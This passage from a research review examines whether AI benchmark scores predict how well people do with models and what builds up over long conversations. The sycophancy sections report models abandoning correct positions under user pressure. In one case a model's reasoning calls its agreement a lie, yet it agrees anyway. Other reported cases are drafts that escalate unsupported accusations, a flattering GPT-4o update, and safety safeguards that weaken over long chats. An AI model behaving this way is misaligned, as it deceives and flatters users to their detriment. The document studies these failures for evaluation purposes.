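| Scope creep | 24.6% | 34.4% | 55.0% |
| Goal shift | 25.0% | 1.6% | 13.6% |

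The merging results come from four models and an earlier set of scenarios, so they don't explain every failure behind the pass rates. Within the merging test, though, the results clearly differ by kind of difficulty. When a model had to track constraints or reconcile conflicting ones, most failures disappeared once it received all the information together. Lost in Conversation found the same pattern.

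For goal shifts, merging the turns fixed only one of 64 failures, and 19 of the 22 cases that had passed no longer did. The models' main difficulty there was questioning the plan they had been asked to carry out, and having several turns may have given them a better chance to notice the problem. The scoring may also be too strict. Reviewers accepted the pass criteria as valid in 89 of 100 scenarios, so a reasonable reply could fail in some of the others.

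In another experiment, Chen and colleagues tested how much a model's earlier replies affect whether it passes. They took scenarios that one model had passed and another had failed, and gave the failing model the successful conversation up to the final reply. It then passed 62.5% of the time. When they gave a successful model the conversation from one that had failed, it failed 60.4% of the time. Models given their own earlier conversations again always got the same result as before. A test with a fixed history, such as TurnWise, can therefore miss failures that a model's own earlier replies would have caused.

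## Does a high score carry over when a real person holds the conversation?

In the multi-turn tests above, a simulated user typically supplied the details in clear messages and never misread a reply. Two studies put real people in that role and gave them tasks with known answers. Both studies compare model-alone accuracy (how often a model is right when it receives the whole task) with user-with-model accuracy (how often a person using the model ends up right).

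### ChatBench: exam questions as conversations

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) turned 396 multiple-choice questions from MMLU into conversations. The questions covered math at the elementary, high-school and college levels, physics, and moral judgment. For the main study, 650 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research, each answered three questions alone and nine with a chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Participants earned $5 plus 10 cents per correct answer. They had to send the chatbot at least one message per question but could otherwise use it as they liked. About half tried each question alone before turning to the chatbot, and the others went straight to it.

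A model's accuracy when tested alone depends on the answer format. Many leaderboards accept only a single letter, so the model can't work through a math problem before answering. Chang and colleagues tested this format and a free-text one, in which the model answered as it would in a chat and GPT-4o then extracted its choice. Each model answered every question 50 times. Across the ten combinations of model and subject, letter-only accuracy differed from the accuracy of users working with the model by an average of 21 percentage points, while free-text accuracy differed by 10. About half of the letter-only gap therefore came from the answer format rather than the user's involvement.

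Free-text accuracy predicted user-with-model accuracy poorly on individual questions. The correlation was 0.45 for people who went straight to the chatbot and 0.46 for those who tried the question first. Some of the shortfall is noise, because only a few people answered each question with each model, but Chang and colleagues calculated that noise alone would have left a correlation of 0.88 to 0.94. Adding people's accuracy without the chatbot as a second predictor raised the correlation only to between 0.55 and 0.63.

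The choice of model also mattered less once people were involved. GPT-4o's free-text accuracy was 25 points higher than Llama's on average. With users, its lead was 9 points when people went straight to the chatbot and 5 points when they tried the question first. A developer could reach a different conclusion from each of these gaps about whether the larger model is worth its cost.

GPT-4o's lead over Llama shrank because users affected the two models differently. People using GPT-4o were less accurate than the model alone on 57% of questions and more accurate on 15%. With Llama, they were less accurate on 39% and more accurate on 44%. Because a stronger model gets more questions right on its own, a conversation can turn more of its correct answers into wrong ones, and a person has fewer mistakes to catch.

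### How a conversation changes the answer

Benchmarks are scored as if the user types in the question, the model answers it and the user accepts the answer. Only 34% of the ChatBench conversations went that way. To see what happened in the others, Chang and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the messages, so the percentages that follow depend on its accuracy.

In one study, there were more than 300 conversations in which a user of GPT-4o got a question wrong that the model always answered correctly by itself. The model gave the correct answer in 36% of these conversations, a wrong answer in 21% and no clear answer in 43%, so users ignoring correct answers explains only about a third of the errors. In 69% of the conversations, the user's first message did not closely restate the question. People often asked something related but ambiguous, for example by leaving out a number that a math problem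 needed.

Conversely, some users finished with the correct answer on questions that the model alone got right less than 10% of the time. The model had supplied that answer in nearly half of these conversations, which suggests that the user's way of asking helped. In the rest, some users must have spotted the model's mistake, but others may have guessed, since a random choice among four options is right a quarter of the time.

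People still did better with a chatbot than without one. Those who tried a question first and then used the chatbot corrected 54% of their wrong answers and spoiled 10% of their right ones. For a person who gets a share *u* right alone, these rates give

$$\text{accuracy with chatbot} = 0.90\,u + 0.54\,(1-u)$$

Someone who is right half the time alone would be right 72% of the time after asking. If the rates were the same for everyone, only people who were already right more than about 84% of the time would do worse by asking.

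### A simulated user trained on real conversations

Studies like this are expensive, so Chang and colleagues tested whether a simulated user could predict the results. Their simulator is a copy of GPT-4o that receives the exam question, writes the first message, and then either asks something else or chooses an answer. They fine-tuned it on the real conversations for 60% of the questions, training it to reproduce users' messages and answers. For each remaining question, they had it hold ten new conversations and compared its accuracy with that of real users.

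| Prediction from | Correlation, GPT-4o | Average error, GPT-4o | Correlation, Llama | Average error, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, letter only | 0.30 | 31 points | 0.21 | 40 points |
| Model alone, free text | 0.49 | 20 points | 0.61 | 20 points |
| Simulated user before training | 0.41 | 19 points | 0.39 | 23 points |
| Simulated user after training | 0.63 | 15 points | 0.65 | 17 points |

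Before training, the simulated user made too few human mistakes and greatly overestimated how well people would do. Training corrected much of this. But for Llama, the trained simulator's correlation with people's results was barely higher than when the model was just given the question (0.65 against 0.61), and with 124 test questions that difference could be chance. The simulator was also trained and tested on conversations with the same two chatbots. A developer would want it to predict how people will do with a new model, which is harder.

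### Medical scenarios and members of the public

ChatBench participants could have copied the full question from their screens, but a person with a health problem has to decide what to mention. Bean, Payne and colleagues studied this with 1,298 UK adults in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. The study appeared in Nature Medicine in February 2026, but the experiment ran from August to October 2024.

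Three doctors wrote ten everyday scenarios, such as one in which a student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the right response to each. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Participants each read up to two scenarios as if they were the patient. They chose one of five responses, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions that led them to choose it.

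The researchers randomly assigned people to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searches the internet before answering) or a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group produced 600 answers. The researchers also gave each model the full scenario and had it answer the same questions alone.

| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
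|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| A relevant condition comes up in the conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User names a relevant condition at the end | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right response | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| User chooses the right response | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which implies that at most about 48% of the control group named one. None of the chatbot groups differed detectably from the control group in choosing a response. GPT-4o's 16-point lead over Llama 3 on this task shrank to a few points at most when people used the models, much as the gap between models had in ChatBench.

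The best-known result, the fall from 94.9% to under 34.5% in naming conditions, probably overstates the loss. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, and wrong entries weren't penalized. This favors a model that gives a long list over a person who writes down one or two conditions. Choosing a response is a fairer comparison because it allows only one answer. On that task, the models alone were right 56.3% of the time and their users less than 44.2% of the time, a loss of at least 12 points.

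### What users left out, what the model said and what users kept

The first problem was that people often left out information the chatbot needed. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that in 16 of them, the user's first message contained only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. One person whose scenario described gallstones never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

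*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that most medical tests of language models begin with a case that somebody has already put into clinical terms, so they skip the conversation with the patient that comes first. Patients may be vague, play down a symptom or misunderstand which problem matters, and doctors deal with this by asking questions.

The models also made mistakes. In two of the 30 conversations, the model began with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones as the user gave more detail. In two others, it focused on one incidental term, such as "Saudi Arabia". In one reply, a model recommended that a user in Britain call an incomplete American phone number and Australia's emergency number.

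Small differences in wording could have serious effects. Two people given the headache scenario, which described a bleed around the brain, both told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. Only one said the headache had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o told that person to go to the emergency room. It told the other that the cause might be a migraine or tension headache and suggested resting in a dark room, according to the conversations in The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). The emergency advice cited the stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which both users had reported.

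The second loss came after the model replied. On average, the chatbots suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of the suggestions were correct. Users ended up naming 1.33 conditions on average, of which 38.7% were correct, hardly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. When asked to explain their choices, two people cited the chatbot's manner, and one of them said it had seemed "pretty confident".

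Averaging the three models and taking 34.5% as the final figure gives a rough breakdown:

$$0.949 \times 0.72 \times 0.50 \approx 0.34$$

The first number is the model-alone rate. The second is the rate in the conversation divided by the model-alone rate (68.6% / 94.9%), and the third is the rate in users' answers divided by the rate in the conversation (34.5% / 68.6%). The third is probably too high, because some users will have thought of a relevant condition without the chatbot.

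If users had described their symptoms fully but had been just as bad at choosing among suggestions, about 47% would have named a relevant condition, roughly the control group's level. If they had instead kept every relevant suggestion, the figure would have been about 69%. By this estimate, a clearer final recommendation would help more than a fuller description of the symptoms. A judge that checks only whether a reply mentions the right condition would miss users' difficulty in choosing, because replies often mentioned the right condition along with others.

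### Exam questions and simulated patients as predictors

Bean and colleagues also tested whether exam questions would have predicted these failures. They used 236 questions from MedQA, a benchmark drawn from medical licensing exams, on the same conditions as the scenarios. The models usually reached the human pass mark of about 60%, but their scores on a condition were largely unrelated to how well people did with the matching scenario. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right. Some of these comparisons use very few exam questions, such as six for tinnitus and ten for the brain bleed, and the resulting noise would weaken any correlation.

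Exam formats can make a model look worse as well as better. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) object to a widely reported finding that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. The test forced the model to answer with a letter and did not let it ask clarifying questions, which is not how people use a health chatbot.

Simulated patients predicted people's performance no better than exam questions did. GPT-4o played the patient in 300 conversations, ten for each combination of scenario and model. The simulated patients chose the right response 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, both well above the rates for real participants. They were also far too uniform, with either all ten or none choosing the right response in 26 of the 30 combinations.

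The simulated users' scores did little to predict which scenarios would be hard for people. If simulated and real users found the same scenarios equally difficult, a line fitted through their scores would have a slope of 1. The slopes were 0.20 to 0.33 for choosing a response and −0.17 to −0.01 for naming conditions. With only ten scenarios per model, these estimates are uncertain by as much as 0.5 in either direction. Bean and colleagues gave their simulator only a written prompt, as Chang and colleagues did before training theirs, and both prompted versions succeeded more often than real users did.

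### How far the two studies reach

The two studies show that a model's accuracy alone is a poor predictor of its users' accuracy. That makes it doubtful that a judged score for a single reply would predict users' accuracy well, but neither study tested this directly or had a judge score the conversations for helpfulness. A conversation can also be useful in ways that a right-or-wrong measure misses, for instance by helping someone prepare for a doctor's appointment.

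All the chatbots date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but leave open whether the people using them will do better too. A model could reduce the first loss by asking about the onset of a headache before answering, and the second by ending with a single clear recommendation.

Participants were also paid small amounts to work on assigned problems. A person in real pain knows where it hurts and has a stronger reason to read the reply carefully, though fear may make it harder to describe the symptoms.

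The results of both studies depend partly on the interface. The researchers connected the models to their own chat windows, whereas a commercial chatbot may add instructions, search tools or memory that change its replies. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) reports that even benchmark scores may not carry over from an API to a chatbot.

### When do people do better with a model?

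Comparing people who have a model with people who don't shows whether the model helps, but finding out whether people get the most out of it requires comparing them with the model alone. In ChatBench, people using GPT-4o did better at math than unaided people but worse than GPT-4o alone.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with models from 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Novices answered difficult biology questions, sometimes over many hours, with either several models or only the internet. Access to the models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The models alone often did better, scoring 60.5% on one benchmark where novices using them scored 42.2%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, novices with models scored higher than the best model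 alone, 27.8% to 21.1%.

Gains on written questions may not extend to practical work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work over eight weeks with or without language models. Four of the 77 people with models completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. So few people finished that the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. The group with models got further through the intermediate steps. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimate that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

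People with medical training have often, but not always, gained more from models than the public did in Bean and colleagues' study. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomized trial with 68 students, those with a model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without one. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors' accuracy was 74.6% with AI and 62.3% without it, after adjustment for differences between doctors and cases. A small pilot, *Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students*, found no gain in speed or accuracy. Students in teams with a model talked to each other less and often left the decision to it, and in three of 18 scenarios all of these teams chose a wrong answer.

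Medical training may help because doctors and medical students know which symptoms matter and can reject implausible suggestions, the two things members of the public had the most trouble with. But the trials also differ in the models used, the difficulty of the cases and whether participants worked alone, among other things, so comparing them can't establish whether training helps.

Even doctors working with a model don't reliably match the model alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with a model and 74% without, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a newer trial, by Everett and colleagues, in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses, but doctors working with it were not clearly better than the AI alone. It also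 cites 2026 reviews that found a benefit for doctors on average, but also widely varying effects and a substantial risk that unfavorable results went unpublished.

### Do people do better with the replies they prefer?

People trust model judges that agree with human preferences, so it matters whether people prefer the help that works. In Bean and colleagues' study, participants who had used GPT-4o were no better than the control group at deciding how to respond to a medical problem and were worse at naming conditions, yet they were more likely to recommend chatbots for medical questions.

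In *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024), 243 programmers had 35 minutes to solve short coding tasks, either without help or with one of several models that completed code or answered questions in a chat. Programmers using CodeLlama-34b took 64 seconds less per task than those without a model, while those using the smaller CodeLlama-7b took 10 seconds more. Yet programmers accepted only 5% of the larger model's suggested completions, compared with 9% of the smaller one's, and rated it less helpful (3.3 against 4.2 out of 10). The larger model was slower to respond in the chat, and its suggestions often didn't fit the surrounding code. With about 30 people per group, the time savings are uncertain.

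In this study, benchmark scores tracked time saved better than preferences did. Models with higher scores generally saved users more time, but not in proportion to their scores. GPT-3.5's chat version scored 85% higher than CodeLlama-34b's on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, but its users were only 8.3% faster, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4o's users were not detectably faster than GPT-3.5's.

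Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*. They had language models write two plans for each of 300 math and trivia questions. Each plan listed the steps for finding the answer without giving it away. People saw both plans and picked the one they thought would help them more, but then had to follow one of the two, chosen at random. In all, 126 people followed plans 4,388 times.

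Skilled people may succeed with a bad plan, so Balepur and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing that separates a person's skill from the difficulty of a task:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \text{logistic}\left(\gamma_i(\theta_j - \beta_i)\right)$$

Here θ_j is the skill of person *j*, β_i is the difficulty of a question with a particular plan, and γ_i is how sharply success depends on skill. A similar equation covers the time taken. The more helpful of two plans for the same question is the one with the lower β. The table shows how often each method picked the plan that people preferred and the plan that helped them. Guessing would score 50%.

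| Method | Preferred plan, math | Preferred plan, trivia | Helpful plan, math | Helpful plan, trivia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users' own preferences | – | – | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 67.3% | 68.7% | 58.7% | 56.3% |
| Six reward models | 53.3–66.7% | 59.7–66.3% | 51.3–60.0% | 50.7–53.3% |

Reward models are trained to score replies, usually on people's preferences. These models and the GPT-4o judge were generally better at predicting what people would like than what would help them. GPT-4o was slightly better than the users at picking the helpful plan, but not by enough to rule out chance.

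These low numbers partly reflect noise in the target. Only about seven people followed each plan, so when two plans were similarly good, the wrong one could easily appear more helpful. Another result avoids this problem. Chance decided which plan people followed, so Balepur and colleagues could compare people who got the plan they had chosen with people who got the other one. The two groups were about equally accurate and fast.

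The reasons were hard to see in advance. For a trivia question about the filmmaker Andrew Stanton's notable works, one plan was to look for his "major films" and the other was to look for his "biggest box office hit". People preferred the second, but several people who followed it searched for that phrase and landed on the wrong page. Everyone who followed the first plan got the answer, compared with two thirds of those who followed the second. Most failures with the least helpful plans happened because people carried out a correct step badly, which a judge checking the plan for errors would not have caught.

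Math and trivia questions with a three-minute limit are a narrow test, and the judge was GPT-4o. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) provides newer evidence on judged helpfulness. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, each handled 1,200 patient conversations of up to 15 turns, and a panel of language-model judges passed nearly every conversation on helpfulness. But pass rates ranged from 32% to 88% on triage, meaning how well the model judged the urgency of the problem and directed the patient to suitable care. A developer who looked only at the helpfulness scores could hardly have told the safest of these models from the least safe, although the triage scores are also judges' ratings and not patients' outcomes.

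## What builds up over a long conversation that no single reply shows?

A model that rarely fails in a single reply can fail often over a long conversation, simply because it has more chances to. If a model gives way to a mistaken user with probability *h* in each reply, independently of the others, the chance that it gives way at least once in *n* replies is

$$1-(1-h)^n$$

If *h*, the chance of giving way in any one reply, is 3%, the model would pass 97% of single-turn tests but have a 53% chance of giving way at least once in 25 replies.

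Other failures come from how replies relate to each other. One reply may contradict an earlier one, or each may go a little further than the last. A judge that receives only the latest message and reply would have no basis for giving any of them a lower score.

### Giving way under repeated disagreement

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Suppose a user asks whether to accept a job offer today, and the model recommends taking a day to read the contract. The user replies that this is overthinking it, and the model agrees that accepting today is sensible. A judge could reasonably pass either reply by itself. The mistake is that the model changed its advice when the user had given no new reason to.

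Early tests of this behavior were short. In a 2024 experiment summarized in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), models reversed about 46% of their answers when the user simply asked "are you sure?", and their accuracy fell by 17% on average.

In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) spend up to 25 turns pressing a model to accept a false belief. Claude Sonnet 5 plays a user who holds the belief and never concedes. At each turn it reads the tested model's last reply, picks one of 24 tactics, such as an appeal to emotion or to common knowledge, and writes a one-sentence objection. Of the 200 opening questions, half rest on a false factual assumption and half on a stereotype. A judge, also Claude Sonnet 5, scores how firmly the model holds the correct position in each reply, from 4 down to 0. A score of 0 means the model has stated the false belief as a general truth in its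 own voice. Tang and colleagues call this a collapse, and it ends the conversation.

The table shows the share of questions on which each model had collapsed after 5, 15 and 25 turns. The factual columns include the 2% to 8% of questions on which the model's first reply already lacked the correct fact.

| Model | Facts, 5 turns | Facts, 15 turns | Facts, 25 turns | Stereotypes, 5 turns | Stereotypes, 15 turns | Stereotypes, 25 turns |
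|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 53% | 65% | 0% | 12% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 70% | 74% | 9% | 18% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 85% | 92% | 30% | 49% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 96% | 97% | 41% | 57% | 62% |

These shares can only rise, because a conversation stops at its first collapse, so the collapse rate among conversations still going is more informative. GPT-5.6 Terra collapsed on 25 of the 100 factual questions in the first five turns, 20 of the remaining 75 in the next five, and 7 of the remaining 42 in the last five. Claude Sonnet 5 collapsed on 42 of 100 in the first five turns and 2 of the remaining 28 in the last five. For these two models, the later collapses seem to come mostly from having more chances to collapse, with little sign that resistance weakened over the conversation. However, the questions on which each model was weakest dropped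 out early, which could hide some weakening on the rest.

Judge errors probably don't explain the results. A person checked 100 verdicts, half of them verdicts of collapse, and agreed with 88. Even if all 12 disagreements were false alarms, about three quarters of the collapse verdicts would still be correct. The comparison between models is less certain, because Claude Sonnet 5 judged its own replies as well as the others'.

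The rates also depend heavily on how the simulated user argues. DeepSeek V4 Pro collapsed on 50% of the factual questions within five turns when the user adapted to its replies, but on only 20% when the user followed fixed scripts from an earlier benchmark. Across models, weaker replies followed 44.3% of emotional appeals and 20.0% of appeals to logic. The simulated user chose when to use each tactic, so the difference may partly reflect timing.

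In 50% to 89% of the collapses that Tang and colleagues examined, depending on the model and type of question, the model's written reasoning still contained the correct position, so most of these collapses were probably not due to ignorance. In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors in the road. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that the sensors detect metal, but agreed with the user at turn 12. In its reasoning, it described agreeing as a lie and planned to add a correction, but it left the correction out of its reply.

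Pressure over several turns can make a model more or less sycophantic. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), three small models were more likely to adopt a wrong opinion when the user repeated it over several rounds than when the user stated it once. But in *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which tested models on questions about images, multi-turn pressure lowered sycophancy in the models' reasoning on every dataset except one of pathology images.

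### Agreement that grows by small steps

Because few people dispute one fact 24 times in a row, *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested shorter conversations with more everyday kinds of pressure. In one example, a team lead is frustrated that a colleague missed a deadline, suspects that it was deliberate and wants help drafting a complaint.

Suppose a team lead asks a model to help write a complaint about a colleague. The model first drafts a factual complaint and points out that a missed deadline doesn't prove intent. The team lead answers that anyone who knew this colleague would understand, and the model adds that the delay "raises concerns". The team lead asks for something firmer, and the model writes of "a pattern of obstruction". After one more request, the draft calls for disciplinary action. Each reply competently does what the last message asked and differs only slightly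 from the one before. Yet the final draft makes a serious accusation for which the team lead never supplied any evidence.

The benchmark has 500 scenarios, each with five user messages and five replies. A simulated user follows a plan but reacts to what the tested model writes, and a judge then reads the whole transcript. Of the 500 scenarios, 390 test for sycophancy. The other 110 test whether the model acknowledges the user's feelings and leaves decisions to the user, because a model can avoid sycophancy by being cold.

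Eight models failed between 26.2% (Grok 4.6) and 64.4% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of the sycophancy scenarios, with GPT-6 Astra at 27.4%. The most common failure was giving up a supported position under pressure. These rates come from deliberately hard conversations. Pulipaka and colleagues built two versions of every scenario, and if only one version made DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fail, they kept that version.

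About 94% of the failures the judge cited came after the first reply. This is good evidence that testing only the first reply would have missed nearly all of them, but weaker evidence that sycophancy grows naturally over time. Four of the five replies come after the first, so an even spread would put 80% of failures there, and the plans also make the user more insistent as the conversation goes on.

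An instruction to put accuracy first sharply reduced sycophancy but made the models colder. Gemini 3.8 Flash's failure rate fell from 64.4% to 7.4% on the sycophancy scenarios and rose from 5.5% to 41.8% on the other scenarios. A longer prompt that asked for both accuracy and warmth lowered its failure rate on the sycophancy scenarios to 24.9% without making it colder. Pulipaka and colleagues tuned that prompt against their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere.

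### Forgetting what the user said

A user mentions that the couch is covered in cat hair. Dozens of turns later, after talking about skincare and yoga, the same user asks for ten easy flowers to keep at home, "e.g. lilies, roses". Lilies are poisonous to cats, but a judge that reads only the last message would pass a list that includes them.

This example comes from *Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 209 Chinese conversations with 12 to 76 turns. Other tasks require the model to use a price that the user has since revised, to work out what "it" refers to after a change of subject, or to withhold a plan until the conditions the user set for it are met. GPT-5.5, the best of 22 model configurations, met every requirement in only 41.1% of its responses. This standard is strict, since some tasks have more than a hundred requirements. The researchers also chose the 209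 tasks from 1,340 candidates partly for their difficulty.

The problem also occurs outside benchmarks. Ye and colleagues reviewed conversations from a large Chinese chatbot that a filter had marked as likely to contain a problem. They confirmed a problem in 1,354 conversations, and 47.5% of those involved a kind of failure that the benchmark tests.

Forgetting is easier to test than sycophancy because the conversation can be a fixed history and the judge needs only a criterion such as "does not recommend plants that are toxic to cats". Models also do worse when users reveal a task piece by piece. That problem is related, but it arises while the user is still supplying the task, whereas forgetting involves a detail that seemed unimportant at the time and that the model has to remember later.

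### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

The best-documented case of sycophancy in a released product is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing it on April 25, 2025, and began to withdraw it three days later. As OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

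The update had generally looked good in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which cover mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. People also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. The signals included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

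Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who had spent time talking to the model, warned that its behavior felt "slightly off", although they were more concerned about tone than about sycophancy. OpenAI's release checks did not include an evaluation for sycophancy. Its quantitative results were good, so it released the update despite the testers' vague unease.

Several changes probably combined to cause the problem, including an additional training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings can favor agreeable replies, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The A/B test then relied partly on the same kind of rating, so it was a poor way to detect a fault that such ratings encourage. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term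 feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

OpenAI first changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, then restored the earlier version. It also added sycophancy evaluations to its release process, promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and planned an optional trial phase for users. Problems with a model's behavior can now block a release even when the A/B tests look good.

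### Safeguards that weaken

In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's safeguards for people in distress work more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation gets longer. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that violates its safeguards.

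A late reply can also be unsafe only because of what came earlier. Suppose a user writes early on that there is no point in continuing, then spends an hour on other subjects and asks for help with a letter giving belongings to friends. A judge that scores each reply separately, without the earlier messages, would pass a kind, well-written letter, and would also pass the first reply if it offered support.

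OpenAI now measures some of what builds up over a long conversation. Its *Update on mental health-related work* mentions evaluations that simulate extended conversations about mental health. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports results for long conversations in which the risk becomes clear only gradually. After new training, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. A second set of tests spreads the warning signs over separate conversations, and ChatGPT carries short safety notes from one to the next. With these notes, GPT-5.5 Instant's safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

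OpenAI does not give the starting rates for these improvements. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 60% to 90% or from 20% to 30%, which would leave very different risks. The test conversations were also deliberately difficult, so neither set of results measures how often safeguards fail in ordinary use.

### What sycophantic advice does to people

The benchmarks above show what models write, usually to simulated users, but not whether it changes what people think or do. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*).

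In the experiment closest to real use, 800 people each recalled a personal conflict and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. They were randomly assigned either a sycophantic model, which endorsed their actions about as often as leading commercial models do, or one that did not. Afterwards, people who had talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale than the other group did. Their willingness to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship was 0.49 points lower.

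Users also rated the sycophantic model's replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were 13% more inclined to return to it. A developer who measured helpfulness by these users' ratings would have chosen the model that left them less willing to make amends.

The experiment had no neutral group. The other model disapproved of the user's actions, so some of the difference may come from its criticism making people doubt themselves rather than from sycophancy making them more certain. Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral replies, but people often took them as approval. The outcomes are also intentions people reported right after the chat, so the study doesn't show whether anyone later apologized.

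### Reliance over weeks

A person's reliance on a model can grow even when every conversation is harmless. Someone might ask a chatbot how to word a message to a friend, ask the next week whether the friend is annoyed, and later ask the chatbot for company instead of calling the friend. Every answer could earn a high score for helpfulness while the person gradually stops talking to friends.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied such effects in 981 people over four weeks, collecting more than 300,000 messages. They randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

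None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect. People who chose to use the chatbot more, whatever their condition, fared worse on these measures. Fang and colleagues assigned the type of use but not the amount, so heavy use may not have caused the worse results. People who were already lonely may have turned to the chatbot more often. Everyone used a chatbot, so the study can't show whether using one was better or worse than using none.

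The evidence about people is uneven. Cheng and colleagues showed that sycophantic replies change people's judgments and intentions in the short term. Over weeks, reliance and wellbeing correlate with heavy use, but no cause has been demonstrated. Collapse after 25 turns and the forgetting of early details have so far been studied only in models, though they probably affect users too.

### Do these harms need interactive tests?

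A judge can find a slur or a false statement by reading a reply, but manipulation, misplaced trust and dependence are changes in a person that often develop over many exchanges. Labeling a reply manipulative doesn't establish that it influenced anyone. To find out, researchers have to let people interact with the model and measure how their beliefs, decisions or relationships change.

Single-turn tests also don't account for differences between users. The same reply may reassure one person and encourage another's delusion, and models adapt to what users reveal about themselves.

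Part of this argument is compatible with inexpensive automated tests. Once an experiment with people has shown that a certain kind of reply does harm, developers can use a judge to check how often a model produces it.

Critics can also point out that much sycophancy is visible in one turn. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models single messages in which people asked for advice or described what they had done or planned to do, and the models endorsed the users' actions 49% more often than people did. On posts from an online forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. In the two experiments where participants imagined a conflict and read one reply, the sycophantic version raised their sense of being right by 2.04 and 1.53 points, both larger increases than eight turns of live chat produced. The two designs differ in other ways,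 since people probably hold firmer views about their own conflicts than about imagined ones, but the comparison does not support the idea that this harm needs a long conversation.

The GPT-4o case fits this objection too. OpenAI's release checks included no sycophancy evaluation, single-turn or multi-turn, so a single-turn one might have caught the problem. General helpfulness scores were the wrong measure of sycophancy, whether or not one turn was enough to detect it.

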